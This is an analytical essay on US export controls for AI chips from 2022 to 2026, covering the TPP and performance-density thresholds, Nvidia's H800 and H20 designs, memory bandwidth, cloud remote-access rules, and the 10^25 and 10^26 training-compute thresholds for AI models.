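Officials acted first by letter. According to Wilson Sonsini, Nvidia and its rival AMD received notices in late August 2022 restricting certain chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) followed on 7 October and added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

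- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting all its connections and both directions.

Like CTP, the test adjusted for word length, so a chip scored 4,800 if it performed 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Exporters used the highest speed that the maker claimed in its manual or brochure. Officials reviewed most license applications with a presumption of denial.

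The rule probably included the transfer rate because chips must keep exchanging partial results when training AI models. A fast gaming chip with slow links is poor at this, so the second condition left such chips uncontrolled. The drafters seem to have based both values on Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, which has a performance rating of 4,992 and exchanges exactly 600 gigabytes per second with other chips over Nvidia's own links.

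### Cutting only the links

The control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a maker could avoid it by falling short on one, as some GPS makers had done with speed and altitude. Nvidia did this by slowing the links between chips. Its A800 is an A100 with the links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and its H800, from early 2023, is an H100 with the links slowed from 900 to 400. Counting the ordinary connection to the rest of the server, the H800's total is about 530, still under the limit. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which AI training hardly uses, but did not reduce its rated performance.

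Cutting the speed of the links between chips can slow training much less than cutting calculating speed. Suppose that in each round of training a chip calculates for 100 milliseconds and then exchanges 18 gigabytes with its neighbours. The exchange takes 20 milliseconds at the H100's link speed and 45 at the H800's, so the round lasts 145 milliseconds instead of 120. A buyer can make up for that with about a fifth more chips. If Nvidia had instead cut the H100's calculating speed to just under the 4,800 threshold, the round would have lasted about 350 milliseconds.

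### The rule of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) concluded that chips below the thresholds could be nearly as good for training as the controlled ones. It dropped the transfer rate from entry 3A090, although its reply to one public comment still claims to have kept it. It also tidied up the performance measure, because companies had complained that nobody agreed on what counted as an "operation". The bureau considered publishing a practitioner's guide, as it had for Adjusted Peak Performance, but decided to write a simpler formula:

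Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its 32-bit performance would give a TPP of only about 2,100.

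The new parameter was performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area excludes stacks of memory and counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface and are typical of manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres and finer. A maker therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors to the package.

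### Why density?

A density threshold makes it harder to get around the rules by buying several small chips instead of one large one. If an H100 were cut into four equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the old threshold, and together they would do the same arithmetic as the original. But each piece would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19.4, and the density threshold would cover it. The density test starts at a TPP of 1,600, so the maker would have to cut the H100 into at least ten pieces to avoid it, and each piece would need its own package, memory and links. Mounting the pieces on one circuit board would not help, because exporters must add up the performance of all the chips on a board, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

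Lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 without a density test would have covered too much, including, as CSET points out, discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Nvidia's 2017 V100, for example, has a TPP of about 2,000 on a die as large as the H100's, so its density is only about 2.5 and it remains uncontrolled.

The main density threshold is 5.92, which is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of about 811 square millimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's largest dies. A small chip therefore meets the threshold if it would reach a TPP of 4,800 when scaled up to that size. The drafters may have derived the figure this way.

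For chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", the rule worked like this for exports to China:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | notice to the bureau |
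| anything lower | | neither |

For a chip in the notice band, the exporter had to notify the bureau before the first shipment. The bureau and other agencies then had 25 days to review the sale, and the exporter learned on the last day whether it could ship. Computer exporters had waited ten days under a similar system in 1998. CSET calls the newer process an "expedited license" because the bureau could refuse, and notes that nobody outside the government knew what standard officials would use.

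The rule also covered more buyers. CSET counts 43 more countries where the chips could need a licence, and companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo needed a licence wherever they operated. These companies could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud companies. The bureau acknowledged this gap in 2023 but closed part of it only in November 2026, with the data-centre limit described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

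### Gaming chips

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres could be exported without a licence or notice if its TPP was below 4,800, whatever its density. Above that, the exporter only had to notify the US government. The RTX 4080, a gaming chip with a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8, needed no licence or notice, but it would have needed a full licence for China if it had been marketed for data centres.

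The more powerful RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so exporting it required notice. Within months, Nvidia was selling a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

This criterion depends on the maker's intent, which numerical thresholds are supposed to make irrelevant. CSET expects officials and lawyers to look for data-centre features, such as a socket for fast links, and for claims in press releases and data sheets. But Nvidia uses the same silicon design in the RTX 4090 gaming card and some of its data-centre cards, and workshops in China reportedly rebuilt RTX 4090s to fit into servers. The bureau probably accepted this weakness because it would otherwise have had to license millions of sales to gamers.

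### The chips side by side

The figures below are rounded and come from Nvidia's published specifications and the reported sizes of its dies. The H100 value fits the estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) that 750 H100s total about 12 million TPP. Memory bandwidth, which neither rule counted, is how fast a chip can read from its own memory.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
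| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 2.5 | 300 | 0.9 | free | free |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | licence | licence |
| A800 (2022) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | free | licence |
| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | licence | licence |
| H800 (2023) | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | free | licence |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,300 | 8.7 | about 60 | 1.0 | free | notice |
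| H20 (2024) | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | free | free |

The October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and the H800, since they calculated as fast as the chips they were based on. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP is 32 short of the 2,400 at which the notice band begins, and its density of 2.9 is just under the 3.2 that would also have put it in that band. Nvidia reportedly used the same silicon as in the H100 and switched off most of the calculating units. The unused area still counts in the density formula, so the density fell along with the TPP. Nvidia also raised the speed of the links back to 900 gigabytes per second, since the rule no longer counted the transfer rate.

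### What the H20 was good at

The H20 is similar to the V100, a chip seven years older, on both parameters of the 2023 rule. But the V100 reads from its memory at 0.9 terabytes per second, while the H20 reads at 4.0, faster than the H100. The 2022 test explicitly excluded traffic between a chip and its memory, and the 2023 formulas didn't include it either.

Memory bandwidth matters for inference because a model produces its answer one short piece of text, or token, at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights for each token. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, for example, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read those weights 48 times a second and the H20 57 times, so for a single user the H20 produces about 20 per cent more tokens. Each token needs roughly 140 billion operations, and the H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its calculating units are therefore busy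 less than 3 per cent of the time, and Nvidia could remove most of them without slowing the answer.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that campaigned against the H20's export, also puts the H20's advantage over the H100 in inference at 20 per cent. This is close to the best case for the H20. A company that serves many users at once can read the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In the simple example above, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. Real services fall between these two cases, because the chip must also read some data for each user's conversation. The H20 is far weaker than the H100 for training, with less than a sixth of its TPP.

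Inference had also become more important since the drafters wrote the rules. By 2025, developers used it to generate training data for new models and to let models reason at length before answering. A chip that was good only at inference was therefore useful for building advanced models as well as running them. The threshold eroded because developers changed how they made models, and officials could not have seen that change by tracking improvements in chips.

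### The memory control and the April 2025 letter

The next rule did control memory, though not memory inside finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply with the memory control by 31 December. That control covers high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. AI chips depend on this memory, and Chinese firms such as Huawei needed foreign supplies of it for their own chips.

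The control again uses a density, the memory's bandwidth divided by its area, and applies above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of the generation used in the H100 has a density of around 7. The bureau set the threshold low enough to cover all the high-bandwidth memory then in production.

IFP reports that news of the plan leaked almost six months before the rule came out, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. In 2023 the bureau had rejected requests for longer notice of new rules, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up.

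The control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a memory stack on its own could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory.

In April 2025 the government closed that route by letter, telling Nvidia that the H20, and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth or link speed, needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. AMD disclosed that its chip for China, the MI308, needed a licence too. IFP had called for such a letter shortly before, arguing that the H20s would end up in what the 2022 rule defined as supercomputers. After the letter, its editors wrote that the government had found the exports in violation of that rule. Nvidia's disclosure, however, mentioned only a risk that the chips would go into a supercomputer.

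The letter was thus the first American control on finished AI chips to use memory bandwidth. Its strict form lasted about three months, until the government said in July 2025 that it would grant licences for the H20. Few sales followed, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged them.

### Did the updates keep up?

IFP argues that officials reacted too late each time, while chip makers could tell from the published rules exactly which property to reduce. It wants the government to have a technical team that forecasts which chips will matter next.

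Officials had said from the start that they would have to revise the thresholds. In 2023 the bureau promised regular reviews, including of parameters that "over time may need to be reevaluated", and CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold and it still allowed advanced AI, she would control it the next day.

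According to IFP, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the government stopped it, a delay consistent with a yearly schedule for updating the rules. The delay in restricting the H20 is harder to defend. Nvidia sold the chip from 2024, the December 2024 update did not restrict it, and the letter came eighteen months after the rule it was designed to comply with.

IFP estimates that about a million H20s were already in China in early 2025, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion. That order equals about 194,000 H100s measured by TPP, but about 1.55 million H100s measured by memory bandwidth. IFP calls it more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI computing cluster, based on the number of chips. Measured by TPP, the order was roughly equal to Colossus.

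The best evidence about models comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models surprised American policymakers around the start of 2025. In its technical report, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2022 thresholds. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around the chips' slow links. The slower links made more work for them but did not keep them from building a competitive model, which is strong evidence against the 2022 test.

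It is weaker evidence against the policy as a whole. A company could no longer buy H800s legally after the 2023 rule, and DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. IFP believes that Chinese firms would have advanced much faster with unrestricted access to the best American chips. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese competitors. IFP replies that Huawei's best chip reached only about 60 per cent of the H100's speed at inference, and that Huawei had parts for perhaps a million of them. CSET, writing after the 2023 rule, left open whether the controls would slow China's military use of AI.

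The rules were meant to make the chips sold to China weaker, so a chip designed to fall below a threshold doesn't by itself show that the threshold failed. The H800 was a worse failure than the H20, because Nvidia complied by cutting a property that buyers could largely do without. The H20 was much weaker for training, though the property officials had chosen to limit was the wrong one for inference.

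IFP proposed two ways to cover inference chips. One was to control any data-centre chip that comes with memory that would need a licence if sold separately. That would reuse an existing threshold, though it would also cover chips with little processing power. The other was to add memory bandwidth as a third parameter alongside TPP and density, with a threshold officials could adjust. The government used that parameter in January 2026, when it eased the review of chips such as Nvidia's H200. To qualify for the easier review, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit.

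## Should a chip threshold stay fixed, rise with the best chips, or count total computing power?

Since October 2022, the licence requirement for AI chips has started at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, just under the rating of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, has a TPP of 54,000, about 11 times the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The next generation, Rubin, should reach about 140,000, or about 29 times the threshold, judging by the peak speed that Nvidia advertises for 4-bit numbers.

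A government can keep a chip threshold fixed, raise it as chips improve, or count the total computing power a buyer gets instead of judging each chip separately. The United States tried all three between 2022 and 2026.

### Leaving the threshold at 4,800

The case for a fixed threshold is that a chip's danger does not depend on what other chips are on the market. The introduction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restates the finding behind the earlier chip rules, that even small quantities of advanced chips could help the armed forces and intelligence services of countries such as China. If so, a chip that was dangerous in 2022 is still dangerous today. The missile negotiators reasoned similarly when they started from the weight of a crude bomb.

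A fixed threshold also lets the gap between the chips American and Chinese buyers can get grow every year, which some officials wanted. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, rejected the older "sliding scale" policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

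The objection to a fixed threshold is foreign availability. By most published estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, two and a half times the threshold of 4,800, though Huawei has struggled to make enough of these chips. Refusing a Chinese company an American chip rated 5,000 therefore achieves little, but refusing it a B300 still matters a good deal. The threshold has eroded only at the bottom of the range it covers. This is a much milder problem than the one facing officials who controlled computer exports in the 1990s, when ordinary office machines came to exceed their thresholds. Among today's gaming cards, only the most expensive exceed 4,800.

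### Raising the threshold for review

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into the regulations on 15 January. Officials now judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They still presume denial for chips that reach either limit.

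The rule left the licence requirement alone. An exporter needs a licence for an H200 just as before, and officials may still refuse it:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Licence needed for China | Review since January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes | case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | yes | case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
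| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | yes | presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | yes | presumption of denial |

The MI325X falls short of the TPP threshold by less than half a per cent. The drafters seem to have chosen the threshold so that two particular products would fall under it, whereas for the previous three years chip makers had designed products to fit under existing thresholds.

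The conditions are unusually detailed. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The buyer must screen its own users, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The easier review doesn't apply to Chinese companies' data centres abroad or to chips shipped to China from a third country, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. This also let Washington collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff.

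Another condition caps shipments of a product to China at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion. That is ten times the 790 million that the previous administration had planned to allow a country like India or Poland over three years.

The January rule raised a threshold once and does not provide for another increase. Its summary limits the easier review to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new chip designed to fit under 21,000 would apparently not qualify. The drafters had learned from the H800 and the H20, which were designed to fit under earlier limits.

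### What a sliding scale could follow

A true sliding scale would tie the threshold to something that moves, and its supporters disagree about what that should be.

One option is to tie the threshold to the best American chip. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended sales of the H20 by saying that it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling such chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A formula based on this reasoning might allow exports of any chip with up to a quarter of the best chip's TPP. With the B300 as the best chip, the threshold would be 13,500.

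The other choice is to tie the threshold to the best Chinese chip. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in 2025. American firms could sell China chips slightly better than those Chinese companies make in volume, and China's total AI computing power would stay below a tenth of America's. The 910C's 12,000 would then be the starting point, if officials accepted that Huawei was making the chip in volume.

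If the threshold were tied to the best American chips, Nvidia would raise it each time it launched a faster product at home, whether or not China had made any progress. The computer thresholds were similarly circular, since officials cited the spread of American machines as a reason to release more of them. Tying the threshold to the best Chinese chips avoids this and comes close to a test of foreign availability, but it requires reliable intelligence on how many working chips Chinese factories produce. Both Nvidia and Huawei have reasons to exaggerate Huawei's strength. Nvidia gains if Washington thinks Huawei is strong, and Huawei may want to attract Chinese customers.

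Both versions hold constant the quality gap between exported chips and the best ones, but they don't limit how many can be exported. Moolenaar's cap on the total was presumably meant to cover this weakness. Four chips with a quarter of the speed do roughly the same arithmetic as one fast chip, although they use more electricity and lose some time exchanging results.

### Slow sales to China

The H200 offered Chinese buyers 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, but they did not get it quickly. In January 2026, Chinese customs officers reportedly received instructions to block the chips. Later that month, Beijing reportedly approved purchases by a few large internet companies, subject to conditions. Chinese officials wanted their companies to buy domestic chips where they could.

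At the end of February, Nvidia told investors that the US government had licensed small amounts of the H200 for Chinese customers, that these had brought in no revenue so far, and that it did not know whether China would allow the chips in. The bureau had expected only about 100 more applications a year. The rule's early months are therefore poor evidence for either the fear that H200s would speed up Chinese AI or the hope that they would hold back Huawei.

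### Counting the total

Sales of chips to countries other than China raise a different problem, because a threshold on each chip can't distinguish a small number of chips from a large one. A few thousand chips in Malaysia or the Gulf may be harmless, while several hundred thousand could train the most advanced models, and any of them might end up with a Chinese company.

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first attempt to deal with this by adding up TPP. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last week. It kept 4,800 as the main test of which chips counted, extended the licence requirement to the whole world, and then sorted countries into groups. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions.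 China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the presumption of denial. Every other country got an allocation:

| Who | Allowance in TPP | About how many H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A country, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| An approved data-centre company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
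| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A country could double its allowance of 790 million by signing an agreement with Washington, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The company allowances did not count towards the country's allowance.

The rule contained a fixed threshold for countries and a rising one for companies. The bureau set the company figures about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. The allowance for the first quarter of 2026 was 1,899 million, so the bureau must have expected a leading cluster of roughly that size, or 120,000 H100s, in early 2025. It expected the requirement to grow eightfold in two years. The bureau published these rising limits in advance, which gave companies certainty but relied on the forecast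 being right.

Because the allowances were written in TPP, a country could buy fewer chips if it chose more powerful ones. The White House described the allowance as "50,000 advanced GPUs", but a country that bought B300s would have used up its 790 million TPP with 14,600 of them.

Exporters never had to comply with the rule because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, the month compliance was due to begin on the 15th, that it would not enforce it. The announcement followed protests from industry and American partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule had asked countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland to accept a ceiling on their computing industry although they had done nothing wrong. Because it was never enforced, there is no record of how well the bureau could have counted chips across more than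 a hundred countries, including those that owners had resold, moved or scrapped.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could also use advanced chips without importing any, by renting time in a data centre abroad and sending its data over the internet. National Law Review links this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the largest importers of American AI chips, though some of those chips were probably smuggled on to China.

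A limit on each chip does not cover renting, because it applies when a chip changes hands. A Chinese company that could not buy a single B300 could still rent 10,000 of them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau's own guidance had treated providing computing power as outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

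The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau and 21 other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Officials review applications case by case. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on the weights of advanced AI models.

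12 million TPP equals 758 H100s or 223 B300s. That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let any one buyer import each year without a licence.

Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily keep a customer below the threshold. The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as one system, whether the links are physical or digital. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. If the operator runs the two sites as one pool, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence. If the sites are separate, each has 6.3 million and the requirement does not apply. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

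The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for finding out who will use their chips. A supplier must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide these checks, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The preamble also covers a customer from outside the listed countries that trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive needs its own licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one.

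The rule also depends on knowing what the chips are calculating, which American inspectors could not check in the 1990s. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or posts, as online shops and social networks do, if someone reports it to the bureau. But the same chips could train a language model overnight, and a supplier in California could not tell.

The measure also leaves out duration. TPP is a speed, so a company that rents 700 H100s stays below 12 million however long it keeps them. In a year, it would get 6.1 million chip-hours, more than twice what DeepSeek reported for training V3 on H800s. The threshold rules out the huge clusters behind the most advanced models of 2026, but a company willing to take longer could still train a model like V3.

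The rule has two further weaknesses, both legal. It doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because nobody has exported them. WilmerHale also doubts whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule, because the bureau had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

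The bureau meanwhile reinterpreted an older control. Its 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the November preamble, the bureau wrote that this had always included chips in a foreign data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, and that companies that had read the rule differently should report themselves. Washington had also used reinterpretation to loosen the missile threshold for drones, but this time it retroactively tightened a control.

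### How each option ages

A rough projection shows how the options diverge over time. It assumes that the best chip's TPP doubles every 18 months, starting from the B300's 54,000 in 2025. TPP grew at about that pace between the A100 in 2020 and the B300, although Rubin is ahead of it. The projection also assumes that the government never changes any of the numbers, and that the hypothetical sliding scale releases chips with up to a quarter of the best chip's TPP.

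| | 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best chip, TPP | 54,000 | 216,000 | 864,000 |
| Best chip as a multiple of 4,800 | 11 | 45 | 180 |
| Best chip as a multiple of 21,000 | 2.6 | 10 | 41 |
| Threshold on the sliding scale | 13,500 | 54,000 | 216,000 |
| Best chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | 223 | 56 | 14 |

A fixed threshold of 4,800 would still cover every chip worth refusing in 2031, along with a growing number of chips that aren't. This creates paperwork for exporters and probably loses them sales, but officials can limit the damage by easing the review policy for weaker chips, as they did in January 2026. The limit of 21,000 for easier review, if it also stays fixed, becomes stricter over time relative to the best chips. It was generous when the best chip was 2.6 times as fast as a chip at the limit, but by 2031 it would let China buy only chips that are long out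 of date.

The sliding scale keeps its ratio of four to one by allowing exports of the best chip of 2025 in 2028 and the best chip of 2028 in 2031. Whether this constant delay is acceptable depends on how much a three-year lead is worth. If the danger lies in absolute computing power, each release allows the export of a chip that officials had judged too dangerous to sell.

The total of 12 million TPP is the same whether the computing power comes from 223 chips or 14, so faster chips alone are no reason to change it, but they do change whom it affects. By 2031 the 14 chips would fit into two ordinary servers, and any Chinese carmaker or bank with an office abroad might rent that much computing power. Suppliers would have to check the ownership of thousands of small customers, and the bureau could face another backlog like the one in its computer inspections.

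Totals also leave out chips that the government does not control. The count of 12 million includes only chips that fall under American rules and exceed the lower TPP and density thresholds, so a cluster of H20s does not add to it. Chinese chips made without American technology would not add to it either, if Huawei began to install them in data centres in Malaysia.

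## How quickly does progress overtake a training compute threshold for AI models?

Government thresholds for AI models are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas the limit of 12 million TPP on rented chips concerns speed. Lawmakers have mostly chosen thresholds of 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26 operations.

A company that rented chips totalling just under 12 million TPP for a year could perform at most about 2.4 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. Training seldom keeps chips fully busy, so the company would perhaps perform half as many in practice, which is still enough to pass the lower threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calculate that one Nvidia A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a thousand of them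 would need about a year to reach 10^25. They estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

### What the thresholds trigger

| Training compute | Where | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | US executive order 14110, October 2023 | reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | revoked January 2025 |
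| 10^23, mainly on biological sequence data | the same order | the same reports | revoked January 2025 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, 2024 | notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | duties apply since August 2025 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, 2025 | published safety information and incident reports | in force since January 2026 |
| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | broadly similar duties | due to apply from January 2027 |
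| 10^26 | US export control entry 4E091, January 2025 | licence to export the model's weights | never enforced, removed November 2026 |

Most of these rules impose duties on the developer but leave it free to sell the model. The executive order required companies to report the results of any safety tests they had done but did not require them to test, though Heim and Koessler think the reporting requirement put strong pressure on companies to do so.

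The duties in the EU's AI Act are aimed at models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in that group. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also include a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its number of users.

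California added a revenue condition. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has some duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The US federal government has since turned to voluntary checks. On 3 June 2026 President Trump signed an order requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release. The framework exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but officials told AI companies in August that they might include these models (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

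### The export control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule introduced entry 4E091, the first American export control on AI models. A model's weights are a file, so a thief or careless employee can send the product of a $70 million training run abroad in hours. The Bureau of Industry and Security feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance.

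The entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Exporters needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. Officials would presume approval for 18 allies and denial for almost every other country, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule also covered models trained abroad on controlled chips. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would have needed an American licence to transfer its own model to another Chinese company in China.

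The export control described in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* counted operations spent on later training, such as fine-tuning, towards its threshold of 10^26. A company could build a closed model on published weights without a licence if its additional training used no more than 10^25 operations or a tenth of the training total, whichever was higher. The control also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model.

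That last exemption would have raised the threshold automatically. If a company had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control on closed models would have begun at 3 × 10^26. This was a form of foreign availability test, since there is little point in refusing a buyer a model weaker than one they can download for free. But the exemption was based on training compute, so a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and much better methods would have escaped control even if it was stronger than the published model. In January 2025 the exemption made no difference, because the largest model Meta had published, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations by Meta's figure.

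When the bureau wrote the rule, it believed that no model yet met the threshold. The government never enforced the control, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 deleted both the entry and its extension to foreign-trained models, as Holland & Knight reports. By then outside estimates put several closed models above 10^26, so the government removed the control when it would have started to have an effect.

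### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Hooker (2024), a computer scientist, says in the critical essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. This is right in that none of the rules derive the danger at each value, but one can see roughly what the drafters were considering.

The American order was designed to cover future models, and Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The EU threshold was just below the most advanced models of the time. The European Commission said in December 2023 that it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. The computer thresholds of 1999, and probably the chip thresholds of 2022, had also followed particular products.

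The state laws seem to have taken their 10^26 threshold from the executive order. California's legislature first used the number in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but imposed lighter duties.

The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. At fourfold growth, leading models take about 20 months to get from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so the choice between these two thresholds matters less than it appears.

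### More models pass the threshold each year

A fixed threshold covers more and more models as developers spend more and computing gets cheaper. In July 2024, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU that had officially passed 10^25 operations, though Heim and Koessler list a few others that had probably done so. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, counted more than 30 models above that level. The first models above 10^26 by outside estimates, including xAI's Grok 3, came out in early 2025.

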